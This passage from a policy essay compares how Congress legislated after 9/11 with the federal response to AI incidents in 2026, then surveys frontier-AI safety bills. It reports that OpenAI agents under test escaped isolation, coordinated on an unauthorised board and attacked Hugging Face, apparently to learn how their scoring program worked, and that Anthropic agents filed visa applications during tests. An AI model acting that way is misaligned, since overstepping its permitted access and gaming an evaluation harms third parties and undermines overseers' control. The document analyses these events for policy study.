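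Corzine tried again on 14 January 2003, but by then the Republicans had regained the Senate and Jeffords had lost his chairmanship. There was also a competing bill, S. 994, and the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* compares the two. Congress acted in October 2006, five years after the attacks, through one section of a homeland security spending law. According to a later Congressional Research Service report, also titled *Chemical Facility Security*, the section put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of regulating chemical facility security for three years and left out water-treatment plants and facilities in ports. It combined parts of two newer bills from the House and Senate homeland security committees, so the preparation behind it had taken place in different committees from Corzine's and centered on a different agency.

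### The migration talks with Mexico

A crisis can also close a policy window that was opening for a different proposal. In the first week of September 2001, President Vicente Fox of Mexico visited Washington and called for a migration agreement by the end of the year. The two governments had been discussing temporary work visas and legal status for Mexicans already in the United States. After the attacks, American officials turned to securing the border, and no agreement followed.

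The talks had not produced a bill, so they can't show what a ready-made proposal can do. They do show that an event can hurt a proposal's chances. Before the attacks, advocates of easier migration could point to a president who knew the border well and got along with Fox, but afterwards they had to explain why letting more people in was safe.

The effect of the attacks is less certain than the timing suggests. *Unexpected Consequences* (Knobel 2014), an undergraduate thesis, argues that they redirected American policy from cooperation with Mexico to security. It compares congressional hearings from before and after the attacks, but the results did not fully reject the null hypothesis of no effect. A migration deal would also have needed votes in Congress, which failed to pass broad immigration reforms in 2006 and 2007, so the attacks may have ended talks that would have failed anyway.

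### Attention without legislation

Three cases picked by hand cannot show how often ready proposals fail. *Widespread Policy Disruption* (May, Sapotichne and Workman, 2009) takes a wider view, examining how the threat of terrorism affected several policy subsystems over 25 years. Policy subsystems are the fairly stable groups of committees, agencies and interest groups that handle a subject such as food safety. The threat disrupted some subsystems much more than others. It drew policymakers' attention in many, but policymaking did not increase in all of them. Creating the homeland security department also changed the role of federal agencies less than one might expect.

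This is evidence against the idea that a large enough shock opens a window for everyone. A proposal's chances depended partly on which subsystem it belonged to, and its backers could do little about that.

*Widespread Policy Disruption and Interest Mobilization* (2009), a companion paper by the same researchers, examined who took part in eight policy subsystems that the attacks had disrupted. Existing theory led the researchers to expect newcomers and a reshuffling of interests, but they found little of either. They suggest that policymakers wanted to reduce uncertainty and so called on the groups best able to help them write and carry out solutions. If that is right, the premise that hurried drafters turn to existing text needs widening, because they also turn to people they already know. They may therefore not ask for an outside group's draft, even if it is excellent.

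### The homeland security department

A proposal for a homeland security department was ready before the attacks, but it still took fourteen months after them to become law. A commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, had proposed a national homeland security agency in early 2001. The agency would have combined the federal disaster agency with the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. In March, Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill based on the idea, so the proposal had a text and prominent backers six months before the attacks.

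President Bush did not want a new department. In October 2001 he set up a White House office under Tom Ridge, a former governor, to coordinate the existing agencies. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill for a department that same month, and his committee approved a version in May 2002. The White House resisted until 6 June 2002, when Bush announced his own plan, which was larger than the commission's. He signed the Homeland Security Act in November.

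Congress created the federal screening workforce, for which nobody had a developed plan, before it created the Department of Homeland Security, which the Hart–Rudman commission had already proposed. If readiness had determined the timing, the department should have come first. But the department needed the president's support, and once he changed his mind, Congress passed the law in less than six months.

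The department's supporters also had to deal with the division of work among congressional committees. In *Political Limits to the Processing of Policy Problems*, May, Jochim and Pump (2013) describe a response in which each committee worked on its own part of the terrorism problem with little connection to the others. That arrangement suited separate laws on airports and bioterrorism, since a single veto could not stop everything, but it was poorly suited to a general reorganisation. Many committees had a claim on the agencies that would move, and they fought over them. May and colleagues describe the resulting law as provisions patched together piecemeal.

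They also argue that the new system focused so heavily on terrorism that it neglected natural disasters, as the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 showed. The commission had built its version around the disaster agency. Any proposal that passes because of one event risks a similarly narrow focus.

### Laws that nobody had drafted

Some of the fastest laws after the attacks were among the least prepared. Congress passed the authorisation to use military force in three days. The White House sent a draft on 12 September, and congressional leaders narrowed it to those responsible for the attacks and anyone who harboured them. They had older war authorisations to imitate, but no one had a bill for this war. Within eleven days Congress had also passed financial aid for the airlines and a fund to compensate victims. The government had rescued companies before, but the compensation fund does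 not appear to have been based on an earlier bill.

So an earlier draft was not necessary. These measures were all short or simple. The main clause of the force authorisation is about sixty words long. Stronger cockpit doors, the newest element of the aviation law, were easy to describe, and the PATRIOT Act's new "significant purpose" test changed only a few words of an old statute.

Creating the federal screening workforce was a long and complex task, and Congress had no ready-made plan for it. Congress instead left the details to a new agency, much as it used broad wording in the 2008 bank rescue to leave the details to the Treasury.

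The premise that hurried drafters use existing text therefore holds best for complicated rules that Congress wants to write itself. In surveillance law, for example, each amendment has to fit definitions and court procedures in older statutes. Officials can draft a payment, a deadline or a grant of broad power in a few days, so preparation by outsiders matters less for those provisions.

### Pressure, anthrax and fear

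Several other explanations could account for the laws of 2001 without giving much credit to preparation.

One rival explanation is that the administration simply got what it wanted. It chose the starting text of the PATRIOT Act, pressed for speed and, according to a Leahy aide, avoided a conference that might have changed the bill. Knobel, summarising the political scientist José Real-Dato, notes that Kingdon's framework does not explain well how institutions affect the choices people make. It leaves out, for example, the administration's control of the first draft.

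But executive pressure was not enough either. The White House opposed making airport screeners federal employees and tried to remove the sunset clause from the PATRIOT Act, and it lost on both. The Justice Department, which had written most of the act's surveillance provisions, could not get its follow-up bill introduced. Executive control explains the timing of the homeland security department very well, and it partly explains whose old proposals entered the PATRIOT Act. But preparation still mattered for that act, because the Justice Department could move quickly only by drawing on requests that it and its predecessors had already written.

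Another explanation is the anthrax letters. *Ten Years Ago, Anthrax Attacks–and Judy Miller–Had Huge Effect* (2011), a blog post by emptywheel, compares the dates of the letters with those of the PATRIOT Act. The post speculates about who was responsible, but its dates are useful. The first letters went out on 18 September. Doctors confirmed the first case on 3 October, and the patient died two days later. Staff opened the letter to Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, on 15 October. A letter to Patrick Leahy, who was negotiating the bill, went astray and was found three weeks after Bush signed the act.

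Most of the act's content was settled before the Daschle letter. The Justice Department sent its draft on 19 September, before anyone knew of the anthrax. The House Judiciary Committee reported its bill on 11 October, according to the U.S. Congress record of the *Provide Appropriate Tools Required to Intercept and Obstruct Terrorism (PATRIOT) Act* (2001). By the next day, both chambers had passed similar versions.

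The votes changed little afterwards. Support in the House rose from 337 to 357 between 12 and 24 October, and in the Senate from 96 to 98. Part of that small rise may reflect changes to the text, such as the return of the money-laundering provisions.

The anthrax attacks could still have weakened the bill's critics in the final negotiations, when the Capitol was in disorder. The evidence from the sunset clause is mixed. The negotiators exempted two more provisions from expiry, which favoured the administration, but also cut the sunset period from five years to four, which favoured the critics. The anthrax attacks are a much better explanation for the bioterrorism law of June 2002, which dealt with dangerous pathogens.

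Public fear is the broadest rival explanation. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) describes simulations by Burns and Slovic that combined surveys with a model of how fear spreads through a community. The simulations predicted that fear would be much stronger after a terrorist attack than after an accident or natural disaster, and that it would rise quickly and fall slowly. The essay also describes "probability neglect", the tendency to think about how bad an attack would be and ignore how likely it is.

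Fear helps explain why almost nobody in Congress wanted to vote against a security law. It does less to explain what the laws contained, because a frightened public has no opinion on whether an intelligence wiretap order should name the telephone company. One might also have expected fear of a poisoned city to pass Corzine's bill, which failed.

The simulations also create a difficulty for the policy-window account, because if fear fades slowly, it is unclear why Congress had only weeks to act. Members may have expected another attack at any time, or wanted to be seen to act. They may also have worried that opponents would organise, as they did within days. By the summer of 2003 a large majority of the House was willing to restrict a surveillance power, although the public may still have been quite afraid, which suggests that a window can close well before the fear has gone.

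Knobel, citing Daniel Nohrstedt, notes that a crisis can also change policy by showing lawmakers what needs fixing, but this kind of learning cannot explain much of the PATRIOT Act. Just Security's *Happy Patriot Act Day* points out that Congress passed the act before any inquiry had begun, and that two later inquiries blamed poor analysis and sharing of intelligence rather than a lack of data. This criticism is fair for most of the new surveillance powers, but less so for the provisions that let investigators share what they had.

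### Almost every law has an ancestor

Another weakness in the historical case for preparation is that earlier drafts are very easy to find. Members of Congress introduced 11,081 bills in 2009 and 2010, and 383 became law, or about one in 29. The numbers for 2001 and 2002 will be somewhat different, but the problem is the same. A historian who starts from a law and searches several Congresses for something similar will nearly always find it, even though following the bills forward would show that nearly all of them failed.

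The bill count comes from *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014), which presents a computer method for finding earlier versions of a law's provisions. The paper applies the method mainly to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance reform, which did not follow a sudden shock. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 (72%) matched sections of bills introduced earlier in the same Congress.

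This figure gives a rough standard for judging the PATRIOT Act. Eight of the nine main provisions sorted in the previous section had some earlier history, which is not unusual by that standard. If 72% of provisions in an ordinary law have ancestors, nine picked at random would include eight or more with ancestors about a quarter of the time.

This standard may be too high, however. Many of the 312 matches were with the committees' own versions of the same reform, which are more like earlier drafts than separate proposals. Only 124 sections, or 29%, matched bills published before the first committee version. Eight out of nine would be striking compared with that figure. But the nine provisions are the famous ones, not a random sample, and a power borrowed from criminal law is different from an earlier bill. It is therefore still unclear whether the content of the post-9/11 laws was unusually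 old.

### Separating ancestry from influence

Wilkerson and colleagues treat a policy idea as a grant of legal authority, meaning a passage that says what a government, company or person may or must do. They divided every version of every bill into sections, which gave them 119,704 different sections and 7.2 billion possible pairs. A quick filter removed pairs with little in common and left about 1.6 million.

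They then compared each remaining pair with an algorithm that biologists use to match genetic sequences. It looks for a run of ten identical words and works outwards, raising the score for each matching character and lowering it for each mismatch, until there are too many mismatches. Two sections can therefore match on one passage even if the rest is different. For example, a failed Senate bill and the Affordable Care Act both required employers to give nursing mothers time and a private place to express milk, though the shared passage covers only 59% of one section and 55% of the other.

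A high score can also come from boilerplate, such as standard wording that sets up a commission. The researchers read 3,400 matches and judged that only about 16% contained a shared policy idea. They used those judgments to set a cut-off score, which caught 97% of the real matches in tests. But about a third of the matches it accepted were false, mostly boilerplate, so they improved the filter before producing their results.

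The method finds connections that people miss. The 312 sections matched 204 earlier bills, but only four of those bills became law on their own. About a quarter of the 204 had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the final act. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* (2018), which presents the same research, calls such provisions hitchhikers and suggests that their low visibility lets members judge them on their merits. The delayed-notice search clause is a counterexample, since the Senate passed it inside a drug bill in 1999 because hardly anyone had noticed it.

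A match still does not prove influence. An earlier bill may have supplied the text, or both may have copied from a third source, such as an agency or a lobbyist. Other members may also have copied from the bill that became law, since most bills are public for months before they are enacted. The direction of copying was unusually clear for the health reform, because its official bill was a six-page measure about mortgages until the Senate replaced the whole text. Even there, Wilkerson and colleagues write that nobody can prove that another bill inspired a given idea. For other laws, they recommend checking whether changes made after a bill's introduction match other bills.

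No published study appears to have applied text reuse to the laws that followed 11 September. The closest is Li (2016), a thesis that traced the contents of four major bills through the financial crisis. In Wilkerson and colleagues' data, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which reformed financial regulation after that crisis, shared 266 policy ideas with bills introduced earlier in the same Congress. The health law, which was only slightly longer, shared 493. This comparison does not support the idea that crisis laws borrow more, but Dodd–Frank came almost two years after the panic, so its drafters had time to write it. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) offers a more recent method, trained on 4,721 human-labelled pairs of legislative texts, but acknowledges that the politics behind such links still needs much research.

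A proper test is possible because the government has published bills as plain text since 1989. A researcher could compare every bill from the 1990s with each stage of the PATRIOT Act, from the Senate amendment of 13 September to the final law, and do the same for ordinary laws of similar length. If a passage from an old bill was already in the Justice Department's draft of 19 September, that would suggest it came from the department's files, whereas if it first appeared in October, that would suggest it came from a member of Congress or a committee.

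Even this would describe only the proposals that passed. Estimating how much preparation helps would require listing the proposals that were ready on 10 September 2001 and similar ones that were not, then counting how many of each became law. One precedent for following proposals forward is a 2005 study by Burstein and others, cited by Wilkerson and colleagues, which tracked 40 policy proposals over several Congresses, whether or not they passed.

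## Did the AI incidents of 2026 open a policy window?

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. In September, an OpenAI executive said that a policy window was open. As of 4 December 2026, Congress has passed no law setting safety requirements for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Historians of the post-9/11 laws already knew which bills had passed when they tried to explain why, but researchers can apply the theory of policy windows to the AI incidents while the outcome is still uncertain.

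### The breach of Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by using software tools, without a person approving each step. Between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, some of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

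Other cases came to light afterwards. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), describes the breach as the first in a series of incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that agents built by OpenAI's rival Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

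### The breach as a focusing event

The breach meets Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event less well than the 11 September attacks did. It was sudden, though, since the whole attack took three days.

It was also rare when it happened, because AI agents had apparently never attacked a real company on this scale. The later incidents made such events look more common. That could increase alarm, as the anthrax letters did in 2001, but it could also make AI breaches seem routine, especially if each one ends without visible damage.

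The condition about harm is harder to judge. The breach killed nobody, and most Americans had probably never heard of Hugging Face. It qualifies mainly as a sign of possible greater harm, since agents able to do this by accident in July might later do it to a hospital or a power company. That risk has to be argued for, whereas the harm from the hijacked airliners was obvious.

The harm fell mainly on a definable community, the companies and programmers who use the platform. That community is small and technical, and it is unlikely to fill a congressman's town hall meetings.

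The breach least satisfies the condition that policymakers and the public learn of an event at virtually the same time. Both groups may have read about it on the same day, but they depended on the companies to tell them. Detailed reports came six weeks later, and news of the visa applications took months. The companies therefore had time to settle on their own account of what happened.

The breach was a partial focusing event at best. The incidents as a whole look more like a fast-moving indicator, as swine influenza was in 2009.

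### What a comparable AI crisis would look like

The most obvious difference between the 2026 incidents and 11 September is that the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and the incidents killed none. But a crisis can lead to a major law without mass deaths, as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the bank panic of 2008 did. Both caused losses that people could see on television or in their own savings.

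The breach of Hugging Face was nearly invisible compared with the September 11 attacks, so politicians could dismiss the danger more easily than they could have dismissed the threat of hijackers in September 2001. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump called the issue a "hoax" on social media on 14 September, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated.

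Attribution was better than one might expect, as OpenAI identified its own agents about a week after the attack. But this also took some pressure off Congress, because the responsible party was an American company that promised to improve its safeguards and then asked for regulation. After 11 September, Congress could not rely on the attackers to prevent further attacks. The cause of the breach was also open to interpretation, and people who blame the test's weak isolation will want a different law from those who blame the model's behaviour.

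An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. This shows widespread worry about the pace of the technology, but it doesn't show that people expected another attack within days. There is also no sign that frightened customers abandoned the AI companies, as they did the airlines in 2001.

These differences suggest defining a comparable AI crisis as an event in which an AI system causes deaths or large losses that ordinary people notice almost at once, investigators tie the harm to the system within days, and nobody can credibly promise that it won't happen again soon.

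Suppose a company's agents shut down card payments in several states for four days. Shops close, and some people can't buy medicine. On the second day the company admits that the agents are its own and that it can't say whether copies are still running. Every member of Congress from those states has angry constituents, and nobody needs a company report to know that something has gone wrong. If engineers had stopped the same agents in the first hour, the technical failure would have been the same, but the event would have been about as visible as the breach of Hugging Face.

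This bar is high because it is meant to match 2001. A smaller event might be enough for a narrow law, such as a duty to report incidents.

### From the June order to the White House accord

The White House had started to act before the breach. On 2 June Trump issued an order that invited AI companies to let the government examine new models before their release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that he had cut the voluntary review period from 90 days in an earlier version to 30. On 3 August the White House said it had finished a framework for these reviews but would not reveal its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

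By mid-September Congress had several bipartisan safety bills to choose from, and Roll Call reported that more kept appearing. Some of this material predated the breach. John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, was working with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill that built on one they had got through committee in the previous Congress.

On 9 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published a statement titled *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, and said that Congress should act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. He wrote that the company had changed its position because of the recent jump in capabilities.

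Lehane uses "window" in two senses. One is close to Kingdon's, a political opportunity that may pass. The other is the time left before a technical deadline, when AI capabilities outpace the institutions meant to govern them. A political window can close well before the technical deadline or stay open after it. Advocates who confuse the two may think Congress feels the deadline as strongly as they do.

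The statement does not name Hugging Face. It bases its case for urgency on the power of OpenAI's new model, Astra, and on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. But one of its proposals closely fits the breach. It would require companies to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models had circumvented, if the models had materially accessed, altered or destroyed the organisation's protected systems or confidential information.

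In Birkland's account, the people a new law would restrict usually try to delay it. OpenAI instead supported a federal law, at least in public. It had something to gain from one, since Lehane wanted consistent national standards and rules that would apply only to a handful of leading laboratories. That doesn't make its support insincere, but a company can favour regulation in general and still oppose the bill that has enough votes to pass.

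Within a week of the statement, Congress looked unlikely to act. Johnson said on 15 September that the companies could police themselves. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution close to a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that AI regulation had not been discussed in depth at their party's policy lunch that day. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window before the November elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a company-controlled "kill switch", but a single objection could block his request. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably in the weeks after them.

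On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of controls. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, and submit to outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that it seems to have no legal force.

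Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The group has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Its charter includes considering whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

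### The November elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). AI was a prominent issue in the campaign, mainly because of data centres. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions against data centres in their platforms (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Political groups funded to support rapid AI development struggled to turn their money into victories, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

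In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 76% would oppose a new one in their community. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres and sided with the industry on only one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

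This result is easy to overinterpret. If the NBC question covered AI and data centres together, as the Free Press Journal describes, a voter afraid of rogue agents and a voter annoyed about electricity bills could have given the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but American networks have usually shared their exit polling, so this may not be independent confirmation. CBS adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all worried voters more.

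Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, argued that data centres stand for a wider fear of losing jobs to AI and paying more for energy. This is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in reading the result that way. Even if he is right, few people seem to have voted because of what happened at Hugging Face.

One AI-related law did pass after the elections. On 3 December Trump signed a bipartisan bill to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. It requires new data centres to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply, according to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026). Congress had argued over faster permits for years before data centres became an election issue. The law is a good example of coupling, because it attached an old proposal,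 popular with industry, to a new public complaint. It should also make data centres easier to build, which most of the angry voters were not asking for.

### Why no safety law has passed

In early December the Associated Press found several AI bills and discussion drafts circulating in Congress but no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Kingdon's three streams help sort the reasons.

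In the problem stream, officials disagreed about what the problem was. Supporters of a safety law pointed to agents that hack other companies and to warnings of AI beyond human control. Voters talked about power bills and jobs. Trump and Johnson thought losing to China was the greater danger. In 2001 members of Congress argued over who should screen passengers, but they all agreed that they had to prevent another hijacking.

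The policy stream had plenty of proposals, which was part of the difficulty, because each member of Congress could hold out for a favourite bill. According to National Law Review, a legal news site, Democratic ideas range from technical standards to a federal charter for AI companies, like those that banks hold.

The most persistent dispute was over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The most far-reaching bipartisan bill, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and some safety advocates and Democrats disliked it for that reason. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

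Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. That would make the bill more attractive to Democrats but could lose the Republican support it needs. Republicans who want one national rule would gain little from a safety bill without preemption. If the bill included preemption, Democrats would have to give up existing state laws in exchange for a federal law whose enforcement would depend on Trump.

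The politics stream was the largest obstacle. The White House offered Congress its own surveillance bill eight days after the 2001 attacks. In September 2026, by contrast, Trump insisted that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Republicans controlled both chambers, so a safety bill could not easily reach a vote without their leaders' help.

The elections only partly changed this. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block a vote, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if every member voted. To get around a veto, the National Law Review suggests attaching AI measures to must-pass bills, as Sensenbrenner did to get the REAL ID Act through the Senate.

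Committee rivalry is likely to slow AI legislation further. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. The Solarium Commission's plan for new cybersecurity committees met the same obstacle. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint AI committee. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

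A special panel may not be essential, though. After the 2001 attacks, committee rivalry was a much bigger problem for the homeland security department than for narrower laws. A modest law on incident reporting could go through one committee, but a general AI code probably could not.

### Executive action in place of a law

The accord and the task force gave the administration an answer to people who wanted a law. Republicans could say that action was already under way and that Congress should wait for the results. Trahan and other Democrats objected that a task force lacks the authority and durability of a statute. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

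At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting gave it more weight.

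The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since from 1 January anyone can ask which of the six companies has hired an auditor. But the accord appears to include no penalty for a company that hasn't, and there is no public sign that the task force has a role in enforcing it. The auditors' independence is also uncertain, because the companies choose and pay them.

Clayton's position seems to have moved a little. On 30 September he said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By 17 October he was telling a television interviewer that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and he cited the visa applications to explain why the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. A task force can study such a requirement,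 but imposing it on every frontier developer, with penalties for not reporting, would probably take an act of Congress.

The closest precedent is President Bush's homeland security office, which eased some of the pressure on him for eight months before he agreed to a new department. Executive action can therefore postpone a statute without preventing it. It may even help prepare for one, if the companies and the government learn how to run audits and collect incident reports. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, said in September that industry should draw up rules for itself and that Congress could then "codify some of them". The risk for supporters of a law is that Congress will be satisfied with a voluntary system that doesn't work well enough to prevent a disaster.

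### No window, or a slow one

The simplest reading of 2026 is that no policy window opened. There is little evidence that Congress could have enacted a frontier safety law at any time between July and December. The incidents produced speeches, bills and much press attention. In Herweg's two-stage scheme, an agenda window opened in September but a decision window did not. On this reading, Lehane and the reporters who wrote a week later that the window was closing were both partly right, because he was judging by the attention and they were judging by the votes.

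The incidents may instead have opened a slower window that will last into 2027. O'Donovan's research on windows that open only after several events supports this reading, as does the change in Congress. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, as Hollings was three months before the attacks of 2001, and she has published principles that include enforceable standards and independent audits before a model's release. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, though they can't yet compel an answer.

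Public opinion also favours action. The National Law Review cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, and suggests that Republicans could reconsider their resistance to it after their bad election result. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. But the National Law Review does not expect comprehensive legislation to pass without a major AI incident, partly because attention will soon turn to the 2028 presidential election.

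The evidence so far fits the first reading better. The second is harder to refute, because a window that can stay open for eighteen months is no longer short, and almost any later law would seem to confirm it. A deadline would make the second reading testable. If Congress passes binding safety rules for frontier models by the end of 2027 without another serious incident, the events of 2026 probably did open a slow window. If it acts only after a new disaster, that disaster will have been the main cause, although the text of the law may have come from the bills and caucuses of 2026.

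## Federal and state bills to test, license or halt frontier models

If Congress passes safety rules for frontier models in 2027, its staff will probably build them from proposals that already existed on 4 December 2026. Five of these would either let the government stop dangerous models or ban a whole class of them. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act appeared only in the week of 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The fifth proposal would permanently ban "superintelligence".

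The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed lapses then. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but the committee process starts over. None of the five bills appears to have had a committee vote, so they will lose little progress.

### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates Obernolte's bill to that month, when it was still a draft. A bill that broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the frontier safety part on 23 July, according to the congressional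 record reproduced in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan lists nothing after that. In September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

The FRONTIER Act would apply to companies that train the largest and most capable models. Coverage would depend on substantial spending on AI research and development, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, which would leave out small firms. Covered companies would have to disclose information about their models, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents. Independent verification organisations would review their practices. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these outside auditors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

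The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no one had yet been hurt. A company that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties.

The July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Some supporters were uneasy about the timing. One statement published by Capitol Releases called for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, and for the sponsors to clarify some auditing provisions.

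Preemption was central to the deal between the two parties. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support an AI bill that overrode state laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her to join him. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, praised it for setting uniform standards instead of leaving them to fifty states.

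On 19 November Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast found that the text of the revised bill had not been published by 26 November, so only the earlier version was available in full. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision.

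The revision is also weaker than many safety groups want. In September a coalition sent the Senate a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), with three minimum terms: binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than federal law. The revised FRONTIER Act would provide for audits and leave stronger state laws in place, but Hashim and colleagues note that it still has no binding federal safety standards.

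### Government testing and licensing

The SAFE AI Act comes from Democratic representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and the discussion draft about two weeks later. The act is unrelated to a Senate bill of 21 July that has the same short name and would prohibit federal use of certain models (AIP, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026*, 2026).

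Under the House draft, government evaluators would work inside frontier developers and test models before the developers released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies that broke the rules would pay civil penalties. States could adopt stronger protections.

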